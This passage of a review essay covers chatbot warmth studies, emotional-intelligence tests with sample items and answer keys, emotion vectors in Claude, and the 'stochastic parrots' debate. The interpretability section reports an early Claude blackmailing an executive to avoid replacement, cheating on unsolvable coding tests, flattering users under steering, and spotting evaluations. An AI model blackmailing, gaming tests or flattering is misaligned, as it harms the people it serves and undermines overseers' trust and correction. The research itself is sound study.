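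In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Emotional conversations also lost their early appeal. People's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones.

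The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put people off, which is another reason for a chatbot to leave out self-disclosure. But the experiment varied warmth, not the order of tactics, so it can't show whether people get bored with the template or with friendliness.

A smaller study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to the template. It gave 19 young adults a support companion for 14 days. The companion ran on Claude Opus 4.8, remembered earlier sessions and asked questions before giving advice. Fourteen participants said the questions helped it understand them.

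Fourteen participants also received replies that seemed generic or scripted, and six described a fixed pool of suggestions. One participant thought a suggestion from this pool, a solitary leisure activity offered during a relationship conflict, would have made things worse. Another began to share less after receiving repetitive advice. Even so, average ratings of helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. One participant had got used to replies that were "almost identical". Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show what a more varied companion would have achieved.

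People can also tire of the replies and still want more of them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and people who had used the warm versions were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. Four weeks with a warm version did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift toward AI in a 28-day study of 981 people who used ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People assigned to impersonal topics showed no such change.

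In that study, people whose conversations contained more validation were more likely to choose AI at the end. Zhan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots repeated tactics were less willing to return. Both results are correlations. They can both be true, since a user may want a lot of validation but not in every reply. Separating the effects of amount and repetition would require an experiment that keeps the amount of validation constant and varies only where it appears in the conversation.

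## What tests of emotional intelligence show

A chatbot can write a well-liked reply to a distressed person without having worked out what that person feels. The term "emotional intelligence" is used for at least four different abilities: recognising an emotion, knowing what will cause or calm it, responding appropriately over a whole conversation, and feeling emotions. Most tests cover the first two. Readers' ratings of supportive replies give some evidence of the third, though usually for one reply at a time. No test score can show whether a model feels anything.

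### Tests written for people

The best-known comparison with people is *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The researchers gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times in separate conversations.

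In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key follows appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a way of judging a situation. People feel relief when something unpleasant ends, so "relief" should score 1 and the other answers 0.

A test of how people handle their own emotions at work gives partial credit. In one item, an employee has finished an important project, and the boss complains about neglected work. Test-takers pick two of four thoughts:

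- I should have been better organised.
- Bosses are never fully satisfied.
- The client was very pleased.
- My boss is always unfair, and I should consider quitting if this continues.

Accepting the situation and thinking of something positive count as healthy strategies, but blaming oneself or others does not. Two healthy choices score 1, one scores 0.5 and none scores 0. Someone who picked at random would average 50%.

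| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Choose the emotion a character most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Choose the two emotions in a longer scene | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for a character | 78% | 52% |

On two workplace tests, the models averaged 86% for managing one's own emotions and 75% for managing other people's. Across all five tests, they averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

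The human scores came from the tests' original validation studies, in which most participants were university students. The statistical comparison also treated 60 runs of six models as 60 separate test-takers, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the gap is too large for this error to explain, since every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average.

### What a high score leaves out

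The answer keys for these tests come from experts or psychological theories. A model that has learned the theory from textbooks can therefore do well, and its score shows how closely its answers match those of psychologists. Matching the key means more on some items than on others. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The options include listening to him at the risk of being late, cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him, and offering to talk another day. The key is based on a theory of conflict management, but kind people could reasonably choose different options.

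Models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because the full item lists for three of the tests are public. But the models got their highest average on the test of managing one's own emotions, which copyright restricts from publication. This suggests that memory doesn't fully explain their scores, although guessing also scores higher on that test than on the others.

ChatGPT-4 could also write new test questions. It produced 105 scenarios, and raters found 88% of them not highly similar to any original. When 467 people took both versions of the tests, the new versions were as difficult as the originals, and scores on the two had a correlation of 0.46. The versions were not statistically equivalent in clarity, realism or variety, but the differences were small. Writing usable questions takes more than remembering answers, though it doesn't require following a real person's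 mood.

The test scenes also supply more clues than most messages do. In an item on blended emotions, Rachel goes to her favourite band's concert. She feels like singing, her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment could last forever. Someone writing to a chatbot might just say the concert was good.

Tests designed for models have had other problems. In *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), models rated how strongly characters in a dialogue felt particular emotions. Their scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, so either score predicts about 94% of the variation in the other. Paech acknowledges that the two tests may measure similar aspects of general ability.

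The current version, EQ-Bench 3, uses difficult role-plays instead. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judges pairs of models by comparing their transcripts of the same scenario, and software combines the comparisons into an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, the test has 45 scenarios, and most consist of three messages written in advance, so the user's next message doesn't depend on how well the model handled the last one. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first with a rating of 1586, but it lists only one other model, Grok 4.1, at 1585.

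Role-plays have no real user, so a judge model's scores can't be compared with what a user felt. The judge may also reward stock supportive phrases, as judges in persona tests seemed to reward surface features.

### Concealed feelings

Models do worse when people don't state their feelings. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on FACET, a set of 480 items in both Chinese and English. The items cover recognising emotions, reasoning about them and responding to people who feel them. All nine models were less accurate on hidden emotions than on apparent ones in both languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

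| Model | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Apparent, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 58 | 60 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 57 | 60 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 48 | 57 | 33 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 38 | 48 | 23 |

In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without suggesting any improvement, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the junior colleague's emotion as grievance, but the answer key gives aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues conclude that models mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. But the distinction is subtle, and some people might also choose grievance. The results compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often people would agree with the key.

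The drop in English is also hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues link differences between the languages to culture, saying that Chinese speakers more often leave feelings implicit. They also describe the English results as "cross-lingual transfer". If they wrote the scenes in Chinese first, translation could have removed some of the clues. That would help explain why even GPT-5 and Gemini, which American companies developed mainly in English, did much better on hidden emotions in Chinese.

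Models seem to have less trouble with mixed feelings when the clues are plain, since they averaged 85% on Schlegel and colleagues' test of blended emotions. FACET has no separate score for sarcasm.

Most models also tended to overestimate the seriousness of a psychological crisis when rating it on a five-level scale. Contradictory signals misled several of them. If a user complained about work but was looking forward to a holiday, these models raised the level of risk because of isolated negative phrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at this task, scoring 77% in Chinese and 72% in English, while GLM-4.5 scored 34% in Chinese. Overestimating the risk is safer than missing a real crisis, but it could lead a chatbot to answer ordinary frustration with a standard warning.

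### Knowing what to say and saying it

Models that were good at recognising emotions were not always good at replying. GPT-5 had one of the two highest scores on FACET's questions in both languages, but it came last of the nine models in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Kimi K2 scored much lower on the questions but came second in Chinese conversation and first in English. Excluding draws, GPT-5 won 11.5% of its comparisons with Kimi K2 in Chinese and 1.4% in English.

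One user described preparing a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out that contrast and asked how it had felt to force a smile through dinner. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a range of solutions.

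In English, GPT-5 had the second-highest rating for helping users regulate their emotions but the lowest for sounding natural, so its weakness in that language was partly a matter of style.

In FACET, models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" received lower ratings for empathy and naturalness. This is compatible with the finding that people like templated replies, because that finding came from comparing models with strangers, while FACET compared models with each other. People can rate a templated reply above what most strangers write and still rate it below a chatbot's reply that mentions the colleague's wife.

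Lv and colleagues suggest that RLHF teaches models "stochastic empathy", a statistical imitation of emotional language. But they compared only finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced this imitation.

### Asking the person in the conversation

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgments about real multi-turn conversations with the participants' own, because a third party can mislabel an emotion. According to Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, only the participant knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted.

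In one AttuneBench task, a model predicts which reply the participant preferred. Three 2026 models on the leaderboard did better than the 33.3% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 53.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.3%. These scores aren't comparable with the 81% on the older tests, because the tasks differ and people's preferences are partly a matter of taste. The leaderboard also has no figure for how often a friend or a therapist would have guessed right.

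Again, models that did well on one part of the task did not necessarily do well on others. Claude Opus and Grok were the best at judging how well replies had met the person's needs, but among the worst at identifying whether the person had wanted advice, validation or a chance to vent. Qwen 2.5 72B did best on measures that covered the whole conversation, but AttuneBench's website reports that the replies Qwen drafted scored nine points below those of the next-lowest model. A judge model scored the drafts, so these scores lack the main advantage of the rest of the test.

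The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore fits a common complaint about chatbots, that they can identify sadness in a message and still answer with a reply that would suit any sad person.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Tests of a model's answers can't show what happens inside the model as it produces them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adapting the method for persona vectors. They started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. They then compared the average activations for each emotion's stories with the average across all the emotions, whereas the persona method contrasts a trait with its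 opposite. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text, since these were unlikely to represent emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, but kept the user's cheerful wording the same, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers of the network.

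The vectors also varied along dimensions familiar from psychology. The one on which they differed most separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. Another separated intense emotions from quiet ones. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple analysis of the words themselves might produce a similar structure.

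### What changed when researchers steered the vectors

The vectors might track emotional content without affecting what the model does, so the researchers also used them to steer Claude.

In one simulation, an AI assistant learns that a company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while weakening it or strengthening "calm" lowered the rate to 0%. The researchers used the early version because the final one recognised such tests too readily to attempt blackmail.

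They also gave Claude programming tasks that had no legitimate solution. When they went from strongly weakening the "desperate" representation to strongly strengthening it, the rate of cheating on the tests rose from about 5% to 70%. In the example they describe, a model steered towards desperation produced reasoning that looked calm and methodical, so an even tone doesn't show that these representations are inactive.

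Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors also made Claude more likely to agree with users inappropriately, and weakening them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, Claude normally replied that people remember coincidences and forget the misses. With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings a gift and asked what the user would love to paint next. This may explain why models trained to be warm become less accurate, although nobody has shown that warmth training works through these vectors.

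Steering the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on how pleasant the emotion was. Very strong "angry" steering disrupted blackmail, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

### How post-training shifted them

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base model with the finished one at the last token before the assistant's reply. Activity at that token predicted the emotional content of the reply well (a correlation of 0.87). Post-training increased activity associated with "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and reduced activity associated with "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When lavishly praised, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished model said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

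This comparison of Claude with its own base model playing an assistant is some of the most direct evidence that post-training makes a model's tone more subdued. It seems to conflict with findings that chat models write more cheerfully than people, but those studies compared other models with human writers.

The change in the vectors after post-training is weaker evidence that the tone became less responsive to the situation, because the change was nearly the same for neutral and emotionally charged messages (a correlation of 0.90). A uniform shift changes the average tone but not how much it varies between situations.

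Another result fits the complaint about sameness better. For eight messages on subjects from chest pains to a boring sales report, the "loving" vector became more active as Claude prepared to answer. Claude seems to prepare a caring response whatever the user expresses, though other vectors did change with the message.

### What the vectors say about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that Claude behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, and that internal representations of the emotion help cause the behaviour. They say this doesn't imply any subjective experience.

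Some results also count against a simple comparison with human feeling. The model's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Researchers looked for a lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant but found no convincing evidence of one. The model also uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. It may retrieve an earlier emotion from the conversation when it is relevant, so an apparently steady mood could consist of many separate retrievals.

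Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In their view, emotions both help a person interpret a situation and reorganise how the person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but they see no sign of the reorganisation. They describe the vectors as learned concepts of emotions, because brain studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion.

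The argument from brain studies is weaker than it seems, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories and averaging would produce a single direction even if individual cases varied a great deal. The argument about reorganisation is stronger, but it goes beyond the evidence. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's attention does not narrow, but the experiments they discuss focused on behaviour. They also count changes in the type and likelihood of responses as relevant evidence, and steering towards desperation produced large changes of that kind.

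Researchers could test this disagreement by strengthening "afraid" and measuring whether the network gives more weight to threatening parts of a text and reasons for less time before acting, and whether these effects last after the subject changes. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept sustained changes across several systems as emotion, even without a body or conscious feeling.

### Does empathy require feeling?

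Psychologists commonly divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* says current AI is capable only of the first. It describes replies that seem to share an emotion as untruthful, because the system doesn't share any experience.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that no AI could provide the empathy that medical care needs. They define clinical empathy as imagining a patient's situation from the inside, guided by an emotional response to that patient. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

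1. Patients disclose more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news when they sense that a clinician is emotionally attentive.
2. That attention depends on motivation and on responding to the patient's emotions as they change.
3. An AI system can only apply rules and inferences about patients to the case in front of it. It has no motive to help, so when it helps it does so by accident.
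4. An AI system therefore can't supply the attention that produces those benefits.

Montemayor and colleagues say that the patient needs to feel something, but the clinician giving empathy may not need to. Their argument therefore avoids disputes about machine consciousness, but it is open to the objection that if the benefits come from the patient's sense of being attended to, a system that reliably produced that sense might produce the benefits too.

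They answer that such a system would either deceive patients or offer something that should have another name, such as feedback on emotions. They also compare AI that understands emotions without sharing them to a psychopath, who can use that understanding to manipulate people. This comparison is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI has no motives, although a company that deploys a chatbot does have motives.

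The psychologist Anat Perry places more weight on the time and emotional effort that empathy takes. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes her 2023 argument that AI empathy involves "no emotional or time cost" and so can't show that its recipient matters. A later version of the argument, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), proposes that people use empathy to judge how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future, and that they can infer less from empathy that is automated or takes little effort.

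Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

odds of caring after a message = odds before × P(message | cares) / P(message | doesn't care)

Suppose a friend who cares would write a long, thoughtful message 60% of the time and one who doesn't would do so 5% of the time. Receiving the message would then raise the probability that the friend cares from 50% to 92%. If chatbots make such messages so easy to write that an indifferent friend would send one 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. When a chatbot sends thoughtful messages to everyone, they are no evidence of how much any one user matters to it.

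### The functional reply

Some researchers focus on how AI's expressions of empathy affect people rather than on whether AI is really empathic. *In praise of empathic AI* argues that such expressions can leave people feeling validated and understood, and that this could improve many lives. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. By that definition, requiring AI to feel empathy holds it to a higher standard than clinicians.

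Tagesson and Stenseke object to judging empathy by the recipient's attitude. They argue that a parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts it, and that therapy can help people who distrust therapists. Attitudes can also change. They cite an experiment in which people rated an AI as more empathetic after the researchers led them to believe it had a caring motive. The experiment also illustrates the risk of deception that worries Montemayor and colleagues.

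They also suggest that an AI devoted to one person could seem more genuine than one that treats everyone the same. This partly answers the argument about commitment, since a companion that remembers someone and will be there tomorrow gives information about the future. It doesn't answer the argument about sacrifice, because the companion gives up nothing to be there.

### What the two sides predict

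If people value empathy because it signals effort, they should value the same words less when little effort went into them, even if a human sent them. The evidence so far supports this. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. The more human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they reported. People also devalue replies they believe an AI has edited.

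A signal of commitment should matter less when nobody expects a relationship. That may be why, in experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had chosen to talk to an AI rated it above a human stranger. A five-minute chat with a stranger is unlikely to lead to a relationship either. A fairer test would compare the AI with a close friend.

Montemayor and colleagues expect patients to benefit less clinically from an AI they know to be an AI than from human empathy, and they say this needs testing. On the functional view, the benefits should be similar whenever patients feel equally understood. In a trial, researchers could tell patients truthfully whether a clinician or an AI was responding, then measure what the patients disclosed, whether they took their medicine and how they coped. The crucial comparison would be between clinician and AI responses that patients rated as equally empathic.

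Ratings of single replies can't replace such a trial. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues came closer, but it compared warm versions of a chatbot with cold ones, not with people.

A result in favour of AI would undermine the claim that its benefits must be weaker, but would not settle whether "empathy" is the right word or whether a frightened patient is owed another person's attention.

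## Does the "stochastic parrots" critique explain it?

People who find chatbots formulaic often call them "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that repeat patterns from their training text without understanding them. The linguists and computer scientists who coined the phrase made several different arguments, none of which was intended to explain why chatbots repeat themselves, although the description seems to account for the stock phrases, the even tone and the automatic sympathy all at once.

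### The octopus on the cable

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a long Twitter argument in 2018 over whether meaning can be learned from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that it can't, and won a prize for the paper at that year's main conference on computational linguistics. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and purposes:

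M ⊆ E × I

*E* is the set of expressions in a language. *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to achieve, which usually concern something outside language, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A language model trained only on text is given expressions from *E* but no intents from *I*, so Bender and Koller argued that it has no way to learn which intents go with which expressions.

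In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply convincingly by praising the idea. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A had supplied the meaning.

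The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about performance, and the prediction has done badly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any model trained only on text would too. Given a few examples, the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right. GPT-3 was a base model trained only on text, so it is a better test of the prediction than today's chat models, whose training includes much more than text.

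This result doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because a defender can say that a model gives the right answer without knowing what the answer is about. But then the claim has little to do with how useful or accurate the answers are.

### What the 2021 paper says

The phrase comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Four people signed it: Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who used the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022) credits three more people in a set of slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Google, which employed several of the contributors, asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru left the company in December 2020, in circumstances still disputed, and the row made the paper famous before it was published.

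Much of the paper is about the harms of large language models. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, where rising seas threaten the islands, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones in their language, Dhivehi.

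Bender and colleagues also argue at length that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The developers of one large collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. This removed pornography but also reduced the influence of online spaces where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

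The paper repeats Bender and Koller's argument about meaning and adds some evidence. Models had scored well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental clues, and researchers had shown this by removing the clues. Those tests involved models such as BERT, from 2018, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Bender and colleagues also argue that people interpret language by forming a picture of the speaker's beliefs and aims, even when they know nothing about that person, so a fluent text seems to have someone behind it. They say a language model has no such aims and is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine.

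"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives an example of the harm fluent machine output can do. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them". The police might have doubted a garbled translation, but this one was fluent enough to look like something he had said.

These arguments don't depend on each other. Web text could over-represent young men even if models understood every word of it, and readers could imagine a speaker behind a text whether or not it had one. Neither point would affect the estimate of carbon emissions.

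### What the critics have said since

Bender has continued to emphasise the reader's role. In 2022, after a Google engineer came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, she argued in *The Guardian* that human-like programs abuse people's empathy. In 2023, she and her three listed co-authors on the parrots paper responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They said it dwelt on imaginary dangers and neglected existing ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

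*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that "AI" is largely a marketing term and describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. Its position on meaning is as strong as before, but the book is mainly about the hype around the technology and what companies do with it.

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Sceptics use the phrase to dismiss language models altogether, which is a broader claim than the paper made.

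### Meaning as a role among concepts

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject Bender and Koller's definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone who has never met a widow can know what "widow" means through its links to marriage, death and spouses. Many words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing in the world. If meaning consists largely of relations between concepts, a model can learn a good deal of it from text, because text contains many of those relations.

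Research on colour gives some support to this view. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the distances between colour words inside language models partly matched the distances between the colours as people see them. The models had learned only from text, so people's descriptions of the world must preserve some of its structure.

Bender answered in 2023 with another thought experiment, in which you are shut in the National Library of Thailand without knowing any Thai, and every book that contains pictures or another language has been removed. With unlimited time, you could learn which words occur together, but Bender argues that you still wouldn't know what any of them meant. Anyone who imagines succeeding is probably relying on outside knowledge, such as what an encyclopedia looks like.

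The example is persuasive partly because it is hard to imagine reading that much. It also makes understanding depend on a link to the world, which Piantadosi and Hill consider only one part of meaning. The two sides largely agree about what a text-only model lacks, but disagree about whether a system without it can be said to understand.

### Boards, maps and rhymes

Another reply draws on evidence from inside the models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained separate classifiers that could identify from the network's activations, with high accuracy, which squares were empty and which player held each of the others.

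The researchers also changed the network's activations so that a piece appeared to have switched sides. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It was therefore using an internal record of the game, not just recalling which moves often follow each other.

One good answer to this is that the list of moves in Othello determines the board completely, whereas no list of sentences determines what is happening on A's island. Another is that success in a game doesn't guarantee that a model will represent a messier world accurately. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included impossible streets, and its directions got much worse when the researchers forced detours.

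Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead in verse. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the new line, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green".

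A system that chooses the last word of a line and then writes towards it is doing more than haphazardly stitching phrases together. But rhyme is a property of form, so a model can plan to rhyme with "rabbit" without knowing anything about rabbits. We would also expect training on verse to teach a model to anticipate rhymes. A better example of a model going beyond form is the "terrified" representation in Claude that responded to a dangerous drug dose, because the danger is a fact about the world.

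Bender and Koller anticipated objections that appeal to a network's internal states. They accepted that these states capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but denied that this amounts to meaning or intent. Under their definition of meaning, even a perfect internal map would not be enough unless the system also used language to achieve something.

### Learning from more than text

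The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that the parrot description fits the first stage of training but leaves out the later ones, which reward models for following instructions and answering accurately. Many models also learn from images as well as text, and some learn to use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

Much of the support for this reply comes from Bender and Koller's own paper. They consider a system trained on a large collection of Java programs, with no information about what the programs do when they run. They argue that it could not learn to execute a program, but note that the answer changes if the data include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Reinforcement learning on programs that must pass their tests provides this kind of information, so on their account a current model could learn some of the meaning of code.

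It is less clear how far this extends beyond code. A test checks whether a program works, but a rater's preference for one condolence over another mainly reflects which words people like to read. Training on such preferences could strengthen the illusion of a speaker without connecting the words to anything. The critique is therefore stronger for supportive replies, where readers' approval is often the only feedback, than for tasks where a model gets feedback from the world.

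### The proofs of late 2026

The most dramatic evidence against the parrot description comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as chance would allow. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

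The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they checked that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

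The proof followed a run of other results. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, according to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). On 4 December, it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the same overall shape as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

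No model could have copied these proofs, because they didn't exist. A system also couldn't have produced the Riemann proof just by writing plausible lines. If each of its 17 million lines independently had a 99.999% chance of being right, the expected number of errors would still be 170, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 10⁷³. Something therefore had to detect and correct mistakes.

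That calculation also supports the critics' case, because much of the correcting can come from outside the model. Lean rejects faulty steps, and people may choose what to try next. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. But the same reporting found that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so expert guidance can't explain all the success.

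A critic could also object that the proofs recombine existing mathematics. One of OpenAI's two routes to the Poincaré result follows a programme that Morrison (2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*) helped to develop as a research mathematician. But mathematicians build on earlier work too, and nobody had completed this step. If recombination can settle problems that defeated experts for decades, the label "parroting" is no longer a good guide to what a system can't do.

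The strongest reply Bender and Koller could give is that formal mathematics is the one subject in which form is enough. Lean checks symbols against rules, which doesn't require understanding what a prime number is, so a system could excel at formal proof without communicative intent. This reply is consistent with their definition, but by giving it they would concede that a model without "understanding" in their sense can make major discoveries.

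Mathematicians and philosophers have raised a separate complaint about understanding:

- Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. The statement also doubted that anyone could be sure it was correct, but it appeared a few hours before the Lean certification.
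- De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share.
- DeMillo and Lipton say that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it.

These objections concern whether people understand the proofs, and leave open whether Claude does. The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence on that question. Someone who understands an argument can usually shorten it, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later said he had let the code grow partly for fun and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

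The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the result under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many readers missed the irony and complained that he had insulted the models.

### From "formulaic" to "parrot"

Suppose the critics are right that models understand nothing. It still wouldn't follow that this is why their answers sound alike. A system that only imitated its training text would use each phrase about as often as the text does:

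P(answer | prompt) ≈ share of such answers in the training text

A literal stochastic parrot would produce text roughly as varied as human writing. "Stochastic" means randomly determined, so its output should surprise readers fairly often. Base models come closest to this description, and they give more varied answers than chat models do.

The details that models repeat most also aren't the most common ones in the training text, as Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse study showed. If a model were only parroting that text, which contains many names, we wouldn't expect it to settle on Elara.

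Imitation explains part of the sameness, because chat models parrot their example answers in supervised fine-tuning. But any narrowness they pick up this way comes from the examples, and a person who had learned to write from one phrasebook would sound just as repetitive.

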